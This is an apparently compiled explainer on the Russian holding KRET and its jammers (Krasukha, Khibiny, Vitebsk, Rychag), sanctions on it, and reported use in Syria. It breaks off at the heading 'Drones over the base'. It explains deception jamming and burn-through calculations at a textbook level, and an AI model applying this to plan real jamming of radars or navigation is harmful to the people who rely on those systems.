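# KRET, Rostec's electronic warfare and avionics holding, and its claims about artificial intelligence

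## What is KRET, and what does it make?

Concern Radio-Electronic Technologies (KRET) is a Russian state-owned holding company that makes military and aviation electronics. Its plants and design bureaus build radar jammers, much of the equipment in Russian cockpits, and the systems Russian forces use to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. KRET belongs to Rostec, the state corporation that controls a large part of Russia's arms industry. Its best-known product is Krasukha, a truck-mounted jammer for use mainly against airborne radars. More recently, the company has advertised artificial intelligence in some of its aircraft equipment. Most public information about KRET comes from the company itself, Russian state media or Ukrainian military intelligence, all of which have a stake in the matter.

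### Electronic warfare in outline

Electronic warfare (EW) is the use of radio energy to detect, disrupt or deceive an opponent's radars, communications and navigation, and the protection of one's own. It usually starts with listening for transmissions, which can give away the transmitter's position. A crew with a good receiver can pick up a distant radar, measure its frequency, pulse pattern and direction, and compare the signal with a threat library, a stored list of known emitters and their signal features. Two receivers some distance apart can fix the emitter's position where their bearings cross, which may be all an artillery battery needs to fire on it. *Russia's Electronic Warfare Force* (Thomas, 2020), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, quotes the retired US general Ben Hodges on Ukrainian troops who could not use an unsecured radio because the Russians would jam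 it, intercept it, or find it and hit it.

Jamming means sending a signal that hides or distorts the one a receiver needs. The simplest kind is noise on the receiver's frequency. In deception, which is more complex, the jammer sends a plausible but false signal, such as a delayed copy of a radar's own pulse, so that the radar operator sees an aircraft at the wrong distance. Protection means defending against jamming. A radio can hop between frequencies faster than a jammer can follow, an antenna can shut out signals from the jammer's direction, and a crew can switch off its transmitter or fall back on instruments that need no radio.

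Radar is an attractive target for jamming because its pulse spreads out on the way to the aircraft and the echo spreads out again on the way back. The strength of the echo therefore falls with the fourth power of the distance R. The signal from a jammer on the aircraft travels only one way, so it falls with the square of R, and the ratio of jamming to echo grows as R². If the aircraft halves its distance from the radar, the jamming becomes four times stronger but the echo becomes sixteen times stronger. The distance at which the radar can detect the echo despite the jamming is called the burn-through range. The calculation is different for a jammer on the ground that protects something other than itself, but the two-way loss still puts the radar at a disadvantage.

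A jammer has no such advantage against communications, because a radio message travels only one way, as the jamming signal does. The jammer has to overpower the message at the receiver. If both transmitters have equal power and similar antennas, the nearer one produces the stronger signal there, so a drone flying away from its pilot and towards a jammer is increasingly likely to lose its control link.

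Satellite navigation signals are even weaker. GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and a modest transmitter can drown out their faint signals at ground level over a wide area. A more sophisticated transmitter can imitate the signals so that the receiver calculates a false position. Because a navigation receiver transmits nothing, the jammer's crew cannot detect it and has to cover an area instead of aiming at a target.

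Armies use different machines against different targets. In one exercise that Thomas describes, Russian troops combined Borisoglebsk, which gathered signals intelligence, with Krasukha, which suppressed aircraft radars and the control channels of drones, and Zhitel, which jammed satellite communications, navigation and mobile phones up to 30 kilometres away. These descriptions come from Russian reporting, which Thomas warns is sometimes overstated. For example, Thomas cites a 2017 article that described the Zaslon-REB system as a protective dome over military forces, and another, published a day later, that described it as covering only small facilities. Thomas could not establish which was right, and most published ranges for Russian jammers are similarly uncertain.

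### A holding inside Rostec

Russia created Rostec in 2007 to develop, produce and export high-technology goods. Rostec grouped the hundreds of factories and institutes it received into holdings by industry. Several companies merged to form KRET in 2009, according to a corporate profile by UNAM, Mexico's national university.

The fullest description of KRET's size dates from 2014. Rostec's *Сильный бренд КРЭТ заложит фундамент для успешного IPO*, a press release for KRET's new logo and website, puts the company at 97 research institutes, design bureaus and factories in 28 Russian regions, with more than 66,000 staff. Revenue in 2013 had passed 85 billion roubles by a preliminary estimate, 18% more than the year before, and three quarters of output was military. KRET planned to reach revenue of 204 billion roubles by 2020 and to float on the stock market, which was the purpose of the rebranding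 according to the release's title.

Later counts are lower. RUDN University in Moscow, which has worked with KRET since 2021, gives more than 70 enterprises and over 50,000 people on its undated page *JSC "Concern Radioelectronic Technologies" (JSC "KRET")*. Rostec's *EW in the Sky and on the Ground* (March 2024) gives about 70 companies. The most recent figure is from September 2026, when Ukrainian intelligence listed 54. That figure counts only the enterprises in one publication and includes firms that KRET manages without necessarily owning. None of these sources explains the fall from 97. Mergers inside the holding could account for much of it, so the fall doesn't show that KRET shrank by almost half.

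Nikolay Kolesov ran KRET at the time of its 2014 relaunch. By December 2021 he had left to head Russian Helicopters, according to Aviation & Defence Universe's *Nikolay Kolesov appointed as head of Russian Helicopters* (2021). By June 2026 KRET's general director was Alexander Pan.

KRET's closest counterpart in Rostec is Ruselectronics, a larger holding whose business overlaps with KRET's. Rostec's *About the industry* credits Ruselectronics with more than half of Russia's production of electronic components. BlackSeaNews' *Майже половина з 155 підприємств російської «Росэлектроники» залишається поза санкціями*, an article on an earlier Ukrainian intelligence list from the same month, counts 155 enterprises in the holding, which also make communications equipment, automated command systems, robots, microwave electronics and computers. Some of their products go into EW systems.

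### Jammers, identification and cockpits

KRET makes EW systems for use on land, at sea and in the air. In the 2024 article, Rostec called KRET Russia's major manufacturer of such equipment and said it makes Krasukha, the tracked Rtut, the Rychag system carried by Mi-8 helicopters, and systems for ships. Rtut interferes with the radio fuses of incoming shells so that they burst too early or not at all. KRET also makes Khibiny for fighters and Vitebsk for helicopters and the Su-25 attack aircraft. Both are defensive aids suites, which detect threats to an aircraft and respond with jamming, decoys or a laser.

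Friend-or-foe identification, which Russians call "state identification", is a separate business. An interrogator on the ground or on an aircraft sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile, since its transponder may be broken or out of range, so the equipment has to be secure and dependable. KRET also makes airborne radars, measuring instruments, electrical connectors and cables. The 2014 press release lists civilian products too, including household appliances, medical devices and control systems for the energy industry, transport and engineering.

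Avionics are an aircraft's electronics, including radar, navigation, displays and flight control computers. KRET's work in this field is mostly routine. At the HeliRussia 2022 exhibition it showed a prototype helicopter control console, which its Ulyanovsk design bureau had modelled on the consoles for two new Russian airliners, the MC-21 and the SSJ New. Rostec's *KRET has Presented a Console for Advanced Helicopters* (2022) lists a multifunction display, a unit that generates navigation data, and a trackball as parts of the console. The console was meant to put flight data, maps and technical documents in one place and reduce the number of separate panels in front of the crew.

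KRET's AP-MVL, an autopilot for small aircraft, appeared in February 2025. It has a digital computer panel and a set of servo-actuators (motors that move the aircraft's controls), connected in parallel with the existing control system. According to Rostec (2025), KRET had patented the design and flown it on a light multi-role aircraft, and it would suit both new aircraft and older ones being modernised. Rostec published no results from the flight test. It also did not say that the autopilot uses artificial intelligence. An autopilot does not need any, since autopilots held aircraft steady long before anyone used machine learning, which is software whose rules are fitted to example data instead of written by hand.

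The largest of these recent projects is a factory in Tambov. ComNews' *КРЭТ инвестирует 2,5 млрд рублей в новое производство авианавигационных систем в Тамбове* (2026) reported in June 2026 that KRET, its Elektropribor plant in Tambov and the regional government had agreed to build it for about 2.5 billion roubles. The planned building has an area of about 12,200 square metres, with 200 pieces of equipment and about 500 new jobs. Elektropribor already employs around 4,500 people. The factory is to produce inertial navigation systems for five Russian civil airliners, including the MC-21 and the Superjet.

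An inertial system works out an aircraft's position without any outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes of speed, gyroscopes measure turns, and a computer adds these up from a known starting point. In the version for Tambov, the sensors are fixed to the airframe instead of a stabilised platform, and the gyroscopes use laser light. Two beams run in opposite directions round a closed path, and when the aircraft turns, the difference between their frequencies gives the rate of turn. Small errors accumulate, so a long flight needs occasional correction from satellites or ground beacons. But jamming cannot affect the inertial measurements themselves, which makes such systems valuable to airlines flying near a war and to missile designers.

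KRET most recently displayed its avionics at Airshow China 2026 in Zhuhai. Life.ru's *Полёт с интеллектом* (2026) lists a satellite navigation system protected against jamming, equipment that measures helicopter flight parameters, an overhead panel for the MC-21, and the Arbalet-AM radar, which the company claims uses artificial intelligence. Life.ru, a news site that receives funding from Russia's digital development ministry, took its claims of safer flights and less work for the crew from KRET's press service.

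### Sanctions and the September 2026 list

The US Treasury sanctioned KRET in July 2014, three months after the press release about the flotation. Ukraine followed in 2021 and the European Union in December 2022. In 2020 KRET ventilators reached New York in a Russian aid delivery, and US officials said the American sanctions did not apply to medical supplies.

Sanctioning the parent company leaves open the question of its dozens of subsidiaries, which Ukraine's military intelligence service has been documenting individually. In April 2025, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War & Sanctions* (2025) described 243 enterprises from three Rostec holdings. The service has since added other holdings, and KRET became the tenth in September 2026. BlackSeaNews' *ГУР назвало заводи "Ростеху", що озброюють армію РФ* reported that the service published files on 54 enterprises that KRET owns or manages,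 and found that no country in the coalition supporting Ukraine had sanctioned 19 of them.

According to the Ukrainian service, the Signal plant in Stavropol supplies small jamming stations for the Iskander-M system's ballistic missile, and a research institute in Kaluga supplies electronic protection units for the Zircon hypersonic missile. Inertial Technologies of Technocomplex, one of the 19, makes navigation systems for Kh-59M2 guided missiles and Orion drones. In its passage on the unsanctioned firms, 24 Канал's *Гонка озброєнь під прицілом* also names Elektropribor, the Tambov plant that is to equip the airliners, as a maker of gyroscopes for the 9M727 missile. The list of products also includes drone motors, anti-drone systems and remotely controlled machine-gun mounts. The service adds that KRET's head company covers shortfalls in the funding of its subsidiaries' defence contracts,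 so money can move between sanctioned and unsanctioned firms.

All of this comes from a party to the war, which publishes the lists to obtain more sanctions and has reason to make the gaps look urgent. The two Ukrainian outlets relay the same publication, so they do not corroborate each other. Some of it agrees with Russian material. The main product lines match KRET's own description from 2014, and ComNews confirms that Elektropribor belongs to the holding. Neither outlet offers evidence for the missile parts beyond the service's statement.

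The 19 firms described as "under no sanctions" are most likely firms that no government has listed by name, and some of them may face restrictions anyway. US rules automatically block a firm if sanctioned owners hold at least half of it, whether or not it is listed. Euromaidan Press describes a similar position in Britain, which had named none of at least 40 KRET enterprises although restrictions reached them through Rostec. Listing a firm by name still matters in practice. Euromaidan Press argues that a British component supplier is unlikely to trace an unremarkable provincial plant through several layers of ownership before signing a contract.

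### Whose jammer is it?

The same layers make it hard to judge KRET by its products. Press reports often credit one Rostec holding with another's system. In 2020, Thomas put the number of EW systems in Russia's ground forces alone at more than 30, in a catalogue that mostly leaves out the manufacturers. Of the three systems that worked together in the exercise, only Krasukha appears among the KRET products that Rostec named in 2024. A report that Russian jamming grounded some drones is therefore not evidence about KRET until someone identifies the equipment and its maker.

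A single weapon can contain parts from both the KRET and Ruselectronics holdings. Ukrainian intelligence attributes the Iskander-M missile's jamming stations to a KRET plant and its flight-data processing units to NITsEVT, a Ruselectronics company.

Corporate reorganisations add to the confusion, because a correct attribution from 2016 may name a parent company that no longer exists. Some accounts place the United Instrument-Making Corporation, a maker of army radios, under KRET, but Ruselectronics says on its own site that the corporation merged with Ruselectronics in 2017, bringing two large electronics groups, Vega and Sozvezdie. The Avtomatika concern joined Ruselectronics in 2021. In November 2026, CNews' *«Росэлектроника» меняет структуру бизнеса* (2026) reported that Vega had handed three enterprises to Vektor, a research institute in St Petersburg that is also part of Ruselectronics.

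## How do Krasukha and KRET's other jammers work?

### From pulse to jamming signal

Krasukha and the radar jammers that KRET builds for aircraft follow the same basic sequence. They receive a radar's pulse, measure it, identify the kind of radar that sent it, choose a response and transmit it. Because the pulse travels only one way to reach the jammer, a good receiver can often detect a radar from well beyond the radar's own detection range.

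For each pulse, the receiver records the frequency, length, strength, direction and time of arrival. In a busy area the pulses of many radars arrive mixed together. A computer sorts them by grouping pulses that share a direction and a frequency, then looking for a regular interval within each group. Changes in strength also help distinguish search radars, which sweep their beams past the jammer every few seconds, from tracking radars, which keep their beams on one target, often because someone is preparing to fire at it.

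The computer then compares these measurements with the threat library. The journalist Kelsey Atherton similarly wrote for the Center for Public Integrity in 2022 that sophisticated jammers scan for signals, match them against known patterns and adjust their response. Looking up a signal in a stored library needs no machine learning, but it depends on the quality of the library. If a radar varies its frequency and interval from pulse to pulse, or has a wartime mode that nobody has recorded, the computer may find no match.

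If the jammer transmits noise, measuring the radar's frequency first lets the crew concentrate the jammer's power. A jammer that spreads 1,000 watts over 500 megahertz puts only 2 watts into each megahertz. If the crew knows the radar's frequency and covers just 10 megahertz around it, the same jammer puts 100 watts into each megahertz.

Producing a false echo takes more skill. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, and each microsecond of delay corresponds to 150 metres. A tracking radar accepts echoes only within a short window around the expected arrival time. The jammer first returns a strong copy of the pulse with almost no delay, so the window settles on the copy instead of the real echo. It then delays each new copy slightly more, and the window drifts away from the aircraft. When the jammer stops transmitting, the radar has nothing left to track and must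 search again.

Many radars also measure a target's speed from the change in frequency that its motion causes. At 10 gigahertz, an aircraft approaching at 300 metres per second raises the frequency of the echo by about 20 kilohertz. A convincing copy needs a frequency shift that agrees with its changing delay, or the radar's software can reject it. Making such a copy can be worth the effort because modern radars add up many pulses in a way that strengthens signals resembling their own. This strengthens a faithful copy almost as much as a real echo, but hardly strengthens noise. Noise can still work, however, against a radar that the jammer's designers understand poorly.

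A jammer can drown out its own receiver while it transmits, so it has to pause now and then to check whether the radar has changed frequency or shut down.

Operators previously had to identify a target from its signal and choose the type of jamming themselves, according to Vladimir Mikheyev, a former electronic warfare chief of the Russian air force who became an adviser at KRET. He was speaking for a 2017 survey by the state news agency TASS, which reported that Krasukha-4 normally runs under automatic control and its operator mostly observes.

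### Krasukha-2 and Krasukha-4

According to The Space Review's *Russia gears up for electronic warfare in space (part 1)* (2020), the government contract for Krasukha-4 dates from 1994 and the one for Krasukha-2 from 1997, but neither system was ready for series production until early 2011. The Gradient institute in Rostov-on-Don led the development. NPO Kvant builds Krasukha-2, and an electromechanical plant in Bryansk builds Krasukha-4. All three are KRET companies. TASS reports that Krasukha-4's antenna system comes from an older jammer, the SPN-30.

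The versions of Krasukha differ mainly in the frequencies they cover. Hudson Institute's *The Fall and Rise of Russian Electronic Warfare* says Krasukha-2 jams search radars in the S-band, roughly 2 to 4 gigahertz. AWACS aircraft use such radars to watch the airspace for hundreds of kilometres around them. Krasukha-4 mainly jams fire control radars in the X- and Ku-bands, roughly 8 to 18 gigahertz. At these shorter wavelengths, an antenna small enough to fit in a fighter's nose can produce a narrow beam.

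The American E-8 JSTARS, which tracked vehicles on the ground, had an X-band radar, though Hudson also lists it among the S-band aircraft. The Space Review reports that Russian officers at a 2015 exhibition said Krasukha-4 could suppress one E-8, one radar satellite or 11 tactical aircraft at a time.

A Krasukha-4 unit has two four-axle KamAZ-6350 trucks, one for the jamming equipment and one for the command post. Rostec also describes two vehicles, one that receives, recognises and transmits, and one that controls the jamming. The original Krasukha-2 had three trucks, and Russian press reports in 2020 described an upgraded version on a single truck. The trade site Army Technology lists the BAZ-6910-022 as Krasukha-4's chassis, but Valka.cz's *1L269 Krasucha-2* assigns it to Krasukha-2, which fits The Space Review's account better.

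Both versions of Krasukha probably work with Moskva-1, which locates transmitters without transmitting itself. TASS says Moskva-1 can do this at up to 400 kilometres, rank the transmitters by danger and assign targets to the jammers, so a Krasukha crew doesn't have to transmit until it has something to jam.

Rostec claims that Krasukha does not affect friendly aircraft because it works within a single control system that distinguishes friend from foe. Such a system can show the crew where friendly aircraft are, but any receiver in the beam that uses the jammed frequency, friendly or hostile, will still pick up the signal. The crew therefore has to keep the beam narrow and avoid frequencies that its own side needs.

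KRET has been working on a successor called Divnomorye since 2012. The Space Review cites Russian reports that it would fit on one truck and combine the functions of Moskva-1 and both Krasukhas. In May 2018, unnamed defence ministry sources expected the first deployments that year. In August 2019, however, Mikheyev said a new KRET system, which he did not name, was still in state trials, according to TASS (2019). If it was Divnomorye, the project was running late.

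### How far can Krasukha reach?

Army Technology gives a range of 250 kilometres for Krasukha-2 and 300 kilometres for Krasukha-4. It is hard to tell what these figures measure. Rostec's figure of 200 to 250 kilometres is the distance at which Krasukha detects an aircraft's radar. An old version of KRET's website said that Krasukha-4 could hide an object from radar at 150 to 300 kilometres, and Valka.cz gives that same range for Krasukha-2. A system might well detect a radar at 250 kilometres but be able to jam it effectively only from much closer.

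The radio horizon sets an upper limit. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth eventually hides an aircraft from a jammer on the ground. The atmosphere usually bends the waves slightly downwards, which extends the view a little, and the standard formula allows for this:

d = 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂)

Here d is the distance in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in metres. For an antenna 10 metres above flat ground, the results are:

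| Height of the aircraft | Distance to the horizon |
|---|---|
| 100 m | 54 km |
| 1,000 m | 143 km |
| 5,000 m | 304 km |
| 10,000 m | 425 km |

Both advertised ranges are therefore possible against high-flying aircraft. An aircraft must fly at about 3,300 metres or higher to be above the horizon at 250 kilometres, and at about 4,900 metres or higher at 300 kilometres. AWACS aircraft normally fly well above both heights. But Army Technology applies the 300-kilometre radius to drones as well, and a drone flying at 100 metres drops below the horizon at 54 kilometres. More power would not extend that distance, and hills or buildings would shorten it.

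Besides a clear line of sight to the radar, a jammer needs a signal that is strong enough compared with the echo. When the jammer stands close to the object it protects, the ratio of jamming to echo grows with the square of the distance to the radar, just as it does for a jammer on an aircraft. The jammer therefore loses its effect as the radar approaches, because the echo strengthens faster than the jamming does. For example, if the jamming is 16 times as strong as the echo at 100 kilometres, it is four times as strong at 50 kilometres, and the two are equal at 25 kilometres. These numbers are illustrative, since KRET has not published the power and antenna data needed for a real calculation.

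An example in *Burn-Through / Crossover Range*, a chapter of a US Navy handbook, shows how little power a jammer can need. A radar transmits 100 kilowatts at an aircraft that carries a 100-watt jammer, yet the echo is weaker than the jamming until the aircraft is about 2.4 kilometres away. The jamming may have to be stronger than the echo to hide it. If it has to be four times as strong, the radar can pick out the aircraft at twice that distance.

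Krasukha's task is harder because a large building or a group of vehicles can reflect far more than an aircraft. The burn-through range grows with the square root of the reflection, so an object that reflects 100 times as much becomes detectable from ten times as far away. A jammer off to one side may also have to transmit hundreds or thousands of times more power for the same effect, because a radar is most sensitive in its main beam.

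This could explain why officers at the 2015 exhibition gave Krasukha-4 a "coverage zone" of only 15 to 25 kilometres against satellites. The Space Review takes the figure to mean that the jammer must stand within that distance of whatever it is hiding. The satellites pass hundreds of kilometres overhead, often beyond the advertised 300 kilometres. Krasukha may still be able to jam them, because their echoes have to travel just as far back and arrive very weak. No single range therefore describes what Krasukha can do.

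### Khibiny, Vitebsk and Rychag

Khibiny protects the fighter that carries it. Rostec describes two containers, one that receives the enemy radar's signal and one that transmits a distorted version. TASS places them on the wingtips. The false signal is meant to spoil the radar's aim or divert a missile already in flight. Because the jammer is on the target aircraft, its signal always comes from the direction in which the radar is pointing. This suits false echoes and means that Khibiny needs much less power than a truck-mounted jammer protecting a distant site. It also puts the aircraft at risk, since some missiles can home in on a jamming signal.

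Russian forces have used Khibiny since 2013, according to TASS, and Rostec lists the Su-34 and Su-35 among the aircraft that carry it. KRET signed a 1.6-billion-rouble contract that year for Khibiny-U, a version that covers more frequencies and more types of target. In 2017, TASS's *Russia at final stage of developing advanced electronic warfare system* reported that development was almost complete. KRET built a related system, Gimalai, into the airframe of the fighter now called the Su-57, with antennas in the aircraft's skin instead of in separate containers.

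Vitebsk has to counter shoulder-fired missiles such as the American Stinger, which radio jamming cannot stop because they home in on heat. They transmit nothing, so a radar receiver gives no warning of them. According to Rostec, the newer Vitebsk has a mirror scanner that detects the missile's motor. The control system works out the missile's position and direction, and the scanner then tracks it. Once the tracking is accurate enough, Vitebsk shines a laser at the missile, which veers off towards a decoy.

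Rostec does not explain what the laser does to the missile. Such lasers usually flicker in a pattern that resembles the signal inside the missile's seeker, so the seeker calculates a false direction to the target. The whole sequence has to fit into the few seconds of the missile's flight. Vitebsk also jams radar-guided missiles. According to TASS, the Su-25SM attack aircraft and several types of helicopter carry Vitebsk, and KRET's foreign customers buy an export version called President-S.

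Rychag is a jammer carried by a specially equipped Mi-8 helicopter to protect a group of aircraft or a site on the ground. The defence ministry ordered 18 of these helicopters. KRET told Army Technology that Rychag uses a database of threats to select the best jamming method for each type of target. This is the library step described earlier. The company also said that Rychag could "completely blind the enemy" within several hundred kilometres.

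The horizon formula shows that a helicopter gives such a jammer a much longer line of sight than a truck does. A truck with its antenna at 10 metres can reach a ground radar of the same height only within about 26 kilometres. From 3,000 metres up, the jammer can reach the same radar from almost 240 kilometres, if it has enough power. Against ground-based air defences, "several hundred kilometres" is possible only if the helicopter flies high, where they can detect it more easily. The jammer would have a line of sight to high-flying aircraft from much further away, but KRET has published no measurements to show whether Rychag has enough power to blind them at that distance.

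### Jammers inside missiles

A missile can carry its own jammer. In June 2017, Mikheyev told TASS that KRET had developed defensive aids suites for various cruise missiles and that the equipment had passed all its trials. Air Recognition's article on his statement, *KRET reportedly testing new defensive aids system for Russian cruise missiles* (2017), listed the cruise missiles then in Russian service but did not identify which would get the equipment.

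The principle suits missiles well, because a small object returns a weak echo. If a missile reflects a hundredth as much as an aircraft, a hundredth of the jamming power produces the same ratio of jamming to echo. A missile heading for the defenders also closes the distance fast. If it travels at 2 kilometres per second and the radar burns through the jamming at 20 kilometres, the defenders have ten seconds left to hit it, so even a jammer that works for only part of the flight may be worth carrying.

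Ukrainian military intelligence (HUR or GUR) named some of the parts in a September 2026 list, reported by BlackSeaNews. The Signal plant's small jamming stations for the Iskander-M ballistic missile are called S200A1. The protection unit for the Zircon hypersonic missile is the 3B228, which comes from the Kaluga institute that developed Khibiny. The list describes the 3B228 only as a unit for "radio-technical protection", so it is unclear whether it jams radars, warns of them or does both.

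HUR also lists an active jamming station, the 9B914, on its page about the Iskander-K cruise missile. It names the Volzhsky Electromechanical Plant as a supplier of the station's components but does not attribute the jammer to KRET.

In December 2025, the Ukrainian service published a diagram of the Iskander-M missile's components and their makers. UNN's *The GUR revealed the production scheme of Iskander-M missiles* reported that Russia had begun to replace the decoys in some of the missiles with Kometa, an antenna system that protects satellite navigation against jamming. The reported change suggests that Russian engineers thought the missile's own navigation needed more protection and were willing to give up decoys for it. It does not show that they removed the jamming stations, which the service still listed nine months later.

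Ukrainian specialists can examine the wreckage of these missiles, so they are in a good position to identify parts. Their lists contain no test results, however, so they don't show how well the parts work. KRET's 2017 statement supports the idea that the holding makes jammers for missiles, but it covered only cruise missiles, so it isn't evidence about the ballistic Iskander-M.

### What would it take to check the boldest claims?

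In the 2017 TASS survey, Mikheyev claims that modern EW equipment makes an aircraft 20 to 25 times more survivable. TASS does not say how anyone arrived at the figure. It may refer to losses, so that a force that would otherwise lose 10 aircraft in every 100 sorties would lose about one in every 200 to 250. It cannot refer to the chance of surviving a mission, since a pilot who already has a 90% chance of returning cannot become 20 times more likely to return.

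To check that, testers would have to fly the same aircraft on the same routes against the same air defences, with the jammer on and off. They would also need to decide in advance what counts as a loss. *Electronic Warfare System Test and Evaluation*, an American report on such trials, describes combining laboratory work with flights over a range that simulates enemy radars. It lists measures such as how far away the radar detects the aircraft, how well the jammer recognises several threats at once, and by how much the missile misses.

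Testers would also need many runs to show that the jammer reduces the loss rate to 0.5%. If they simulated 100 attacks and recorded no losses, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. They would need about 600 attacks without a loss to be 95% confident that it was no higher than 0.5%. The result would apply only to the radars and missiles in the test. KRET would have had trouble obtaining current Western systems for a trial, and a simulation of them would be only as accurate as the intelligence used to build it.

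Army Recognition's *1RL257 or Krasukha-4 Jamming Station* repeats another claim, that Krasukha-4 can damage equipment as well as jam it. A rough calculation gives reason for caution. A 10-kilowatt transmitter with an antenna that concentrates its power a thousandfold would deliver less than a tenth of a milliwatt per square metre at 100 kilometres. That is plenty to swamp a receiver built to detect faint echoes, but very little for burning out electronics. Damage is more plausible at much shorter distances. To support the claim, KRET would have to publish the power, the distance and the type of equipment that failed.

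The advertised ranges would be easier to check. An independent team would need a Krasukha, an aircraft with a known radar, and an object for the radar to find. The team could record the distance at which the radar detects the object with the jammer on and off, and repeat the flight at several heights and from several directions. Without a trial, engineers with a captured vehicle could measure its power, antenna and frequencies, and calculate its range against radars they know.

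## What was reported of these systems in Syria and Ukraine?

No trial results have been published, so outsiders have had to judge Krasukha by reports from the wars in Syria and Ukraine. Journalists often knew that a jammer was in an area and that radios, drones or navigation had failed nearby, and they attributed the failures to the jammer. Readers can check such reports by frequency, because a jammer mainly affects receivers tuned to the frequencies it transmits. The table compares some common signals with the bands that Western analysts report for Krasukha-2 (2 to 4 gigahertz) and Krasukha-4 (about 8 to 18 gigahertz).

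| Signal | Typical frequency (GHz) | Krasukha version that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Army voice radios | 0.03–0.4 | Neither |
| GPS | 1.2–1.6 | Neither |
| Control links of small drones | Often 2.4 or 5.8 | Krasukha-2, at 2.4 only |
| AWACS search radars | 2–4 | Krasukha-2 |
| Fighter radars | 8–12 | Krasukha-4 |
| Satellite links of large drones | Often 11–15 | Krasukha-4 |

The check is reliable only if the reported bands are accurate. C4ADS's *Above Us Only Stars*, an American study of satellite-navigation interference, found conflicting accounts of Krasukha-4, some of which credit it with blocking GPS. According to Russian reports of the exercise described earlier, Krasukha also suppressed drones' control channels. But an antenna and amplifier built for wavelengths of about 3 centimetres work poorly at GPS wavelengths of about 20 centimetres, so KRET would probably have had to add separate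 equipment to block GPS.

### Krasukha-4 at Hmeimim

According to International Business Times UK, observers spotted KRET's Krasukha-4 jammer in Syria on 5 October 2015, days after Russia began its air campaign. The defence information company IHS analysed satellite images and located the jammer at the northern end of Hmeimim, the Russian air base near Latakia. Russian news videos from 2015 and 2017, cited by C4ADS, appear to confirm this. There is little reason to doubt that the jammer was there, and its reported job, hiding air-defence missiles from radar reconnaissance, fits its design.

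What it achieved is much less clear. The best independent measurements from the base concern GPS. C4ADS and the University of Texas at Austin used a receiver on the International Space Station to record signals on three days in spring 2018, and found interference each time. As the station passes a transmitter, the frequency it receives shifts in a pattern that depends on the transmitter's position. By combining the three passes, the researchers traced the source to Hmeimim.

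The false signals imitated GPS satellites but carried no navigation data. A receiver would therefore show that it had found satellites but fail to calculate a position. For an aircraft in the transmitter's line of sight, the false signals would be more than 500 times as strong as the real ones. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *GPS interference affecting Israel originated from Russian base in Syria* links the same base to disruption in Israel.

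A known Krasukha-4 position lay within about 350 metres of the estimated source, but the frequency does not fit that system, and C4ADS says it is unknown whether Krasukha was responsible. Zhitel is a better candidate because the Russian government acknowledges that it can jam GPS, but the satellite images were too coarse to confirm a Zhitel at the base. Two closed hangars stood in the area where the researchers expected to find the transmitter, and one seemed to have a raised arm that could conceal an antenna. Zhitel is not among the KRET products that Rostec named in 2024.

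Four American officials told the NBC reporter Courtney Kube that Russia was jamming the GPS receivers of small American surveillance drones in Syria, including some receivers with protection against jamming. They did not name the equipment responsible. *Russia is successfully jamming American drones in Syria* (Kube, 2018) reported that the larger Predators and Reapers had not been affected. If Krasukha-4 had been the cause, one might expect the larger drones to be affected instead, because they carry radars and satellite links in its reported band.

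Later that April, General Raymond Thomas, the head of US Special Operations Command, called Syria "the most aggressive EW environment on the planet". He said adversaries were knocking out communications and disabling American aircraft, but reports differed on which aircraft he named. Breaking Defense (2018) reported "EC-130", a plane that carries jammers. The War Zone's *American General Says Adversaries Are Jamming AC-130 Gunships in Syria* reported "AC-130", a gunship that relies on radio links to tell targets from friendly troops. Thomas did not name Russia. Everstine's *US Forces Face Growing Electronic Warfare Threat in Syria* reported that when senators asked Defense Secretary Jim Mattis about the remark two days later, he said he could not blame the Russians "right now", because Syrian and Iranian forces were on the same battlefield.

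### The Turkish coup story

According to one story, Krasukha-4 helped to save the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdogan. On 20 July 2016, days after the failed coup against him, Iran's Fars news agency reported that Russian forces had intercepted Turkish army messages about the plot and that Moscow had warned Turkish intelligence. Fars cited Arab media, which cited unnamed diplomats in Ankara. According to TASS, these diplomats were not sure which Russian station had intercepted the messages and mentioned only an intelligence unit at Hmeimim with advanced listening equipment.

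Defense Mirror's *Russia's Krasukha-4 Electronic Countermeasure System Alerted Erdogan Of Coup* stated as fact, without giving a source, that Krasukha-4 had "hacked into" the electronics of Turkish helicopters, aircraft and ground vehicles. Arkin (2016), in *Russia Informed Erdogan of the Impending Coup*, published the same sentence almost word for word and credited a defence news site, so that article does not count as a second source.

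The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said he had no information about a warning, although Russia had an obvious interest in taking credit for one. A Turkish deputy prime minister, Mehmet Simsek, gave TASS the same answer. Neither statement rules out a warning, and Russia may have intercepted something.

However, Krasukha-4 is unlikely to have done this. Armada International's *All Yours. Krasukha, Krasukha, Krasukha, Ja, Ja!* gives its lowest frequency as 8.5 gigahertz, at least 20 times the frequency of ordinary army radios. Its receiver measures radar pulses, which is a different task from decoding encrypted speech. Hmeimim is also more than 500 kilometres from Ankara, far beyond the radio horizon for radios on the ground or in low-flying helicopters. A listening aircraft or a shortwave station could have overcome the distance, but either would be a different system from Krasukha-4.

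### Jamming the Tomahawk

In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at Syrian government targets after a suspected chemical attack. Two weeks later the Russian military displayed fragments of what it said were unexploded American Tomahawk cruise missiles. In May, KRET's Vladimir Mikheyev told the state agency RIA Novosti that KRET was studying the recovered missiles and would develop new electronic warfare systems within three years. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Develop New Electronic Warfare Systems*, he said this would help KRET jam Tomahawks "at all stages of their combat use".

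The Pentagon dismissed the Russian claims about captured missiles as disinformation. Justin Bronk, an air combat specialist at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, thought Russia and Syria probably had only fragments of missiles that had exploded. RUSI's *Russia says Syria 'captured' a US missile from the strike* (2018) reports his view that the fragments would not be much use.

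An intact missile would help a jammer's designers. They could examine its satellite-navigation antenna and measure the frequency of the radar altimeter, which it uses to compare the ground below with a stored map. But a Tomahawk also navigates with inertial sensors and can match camera images of the ground, and radio jamming affects neither. Mikheyev's promise to jam it more effectively at every stage is therefore doubtful even if KRET had a complete missile. He did not name the planned equipment, so it is hard to tell whether KRET ever built it.

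### Drones over the base

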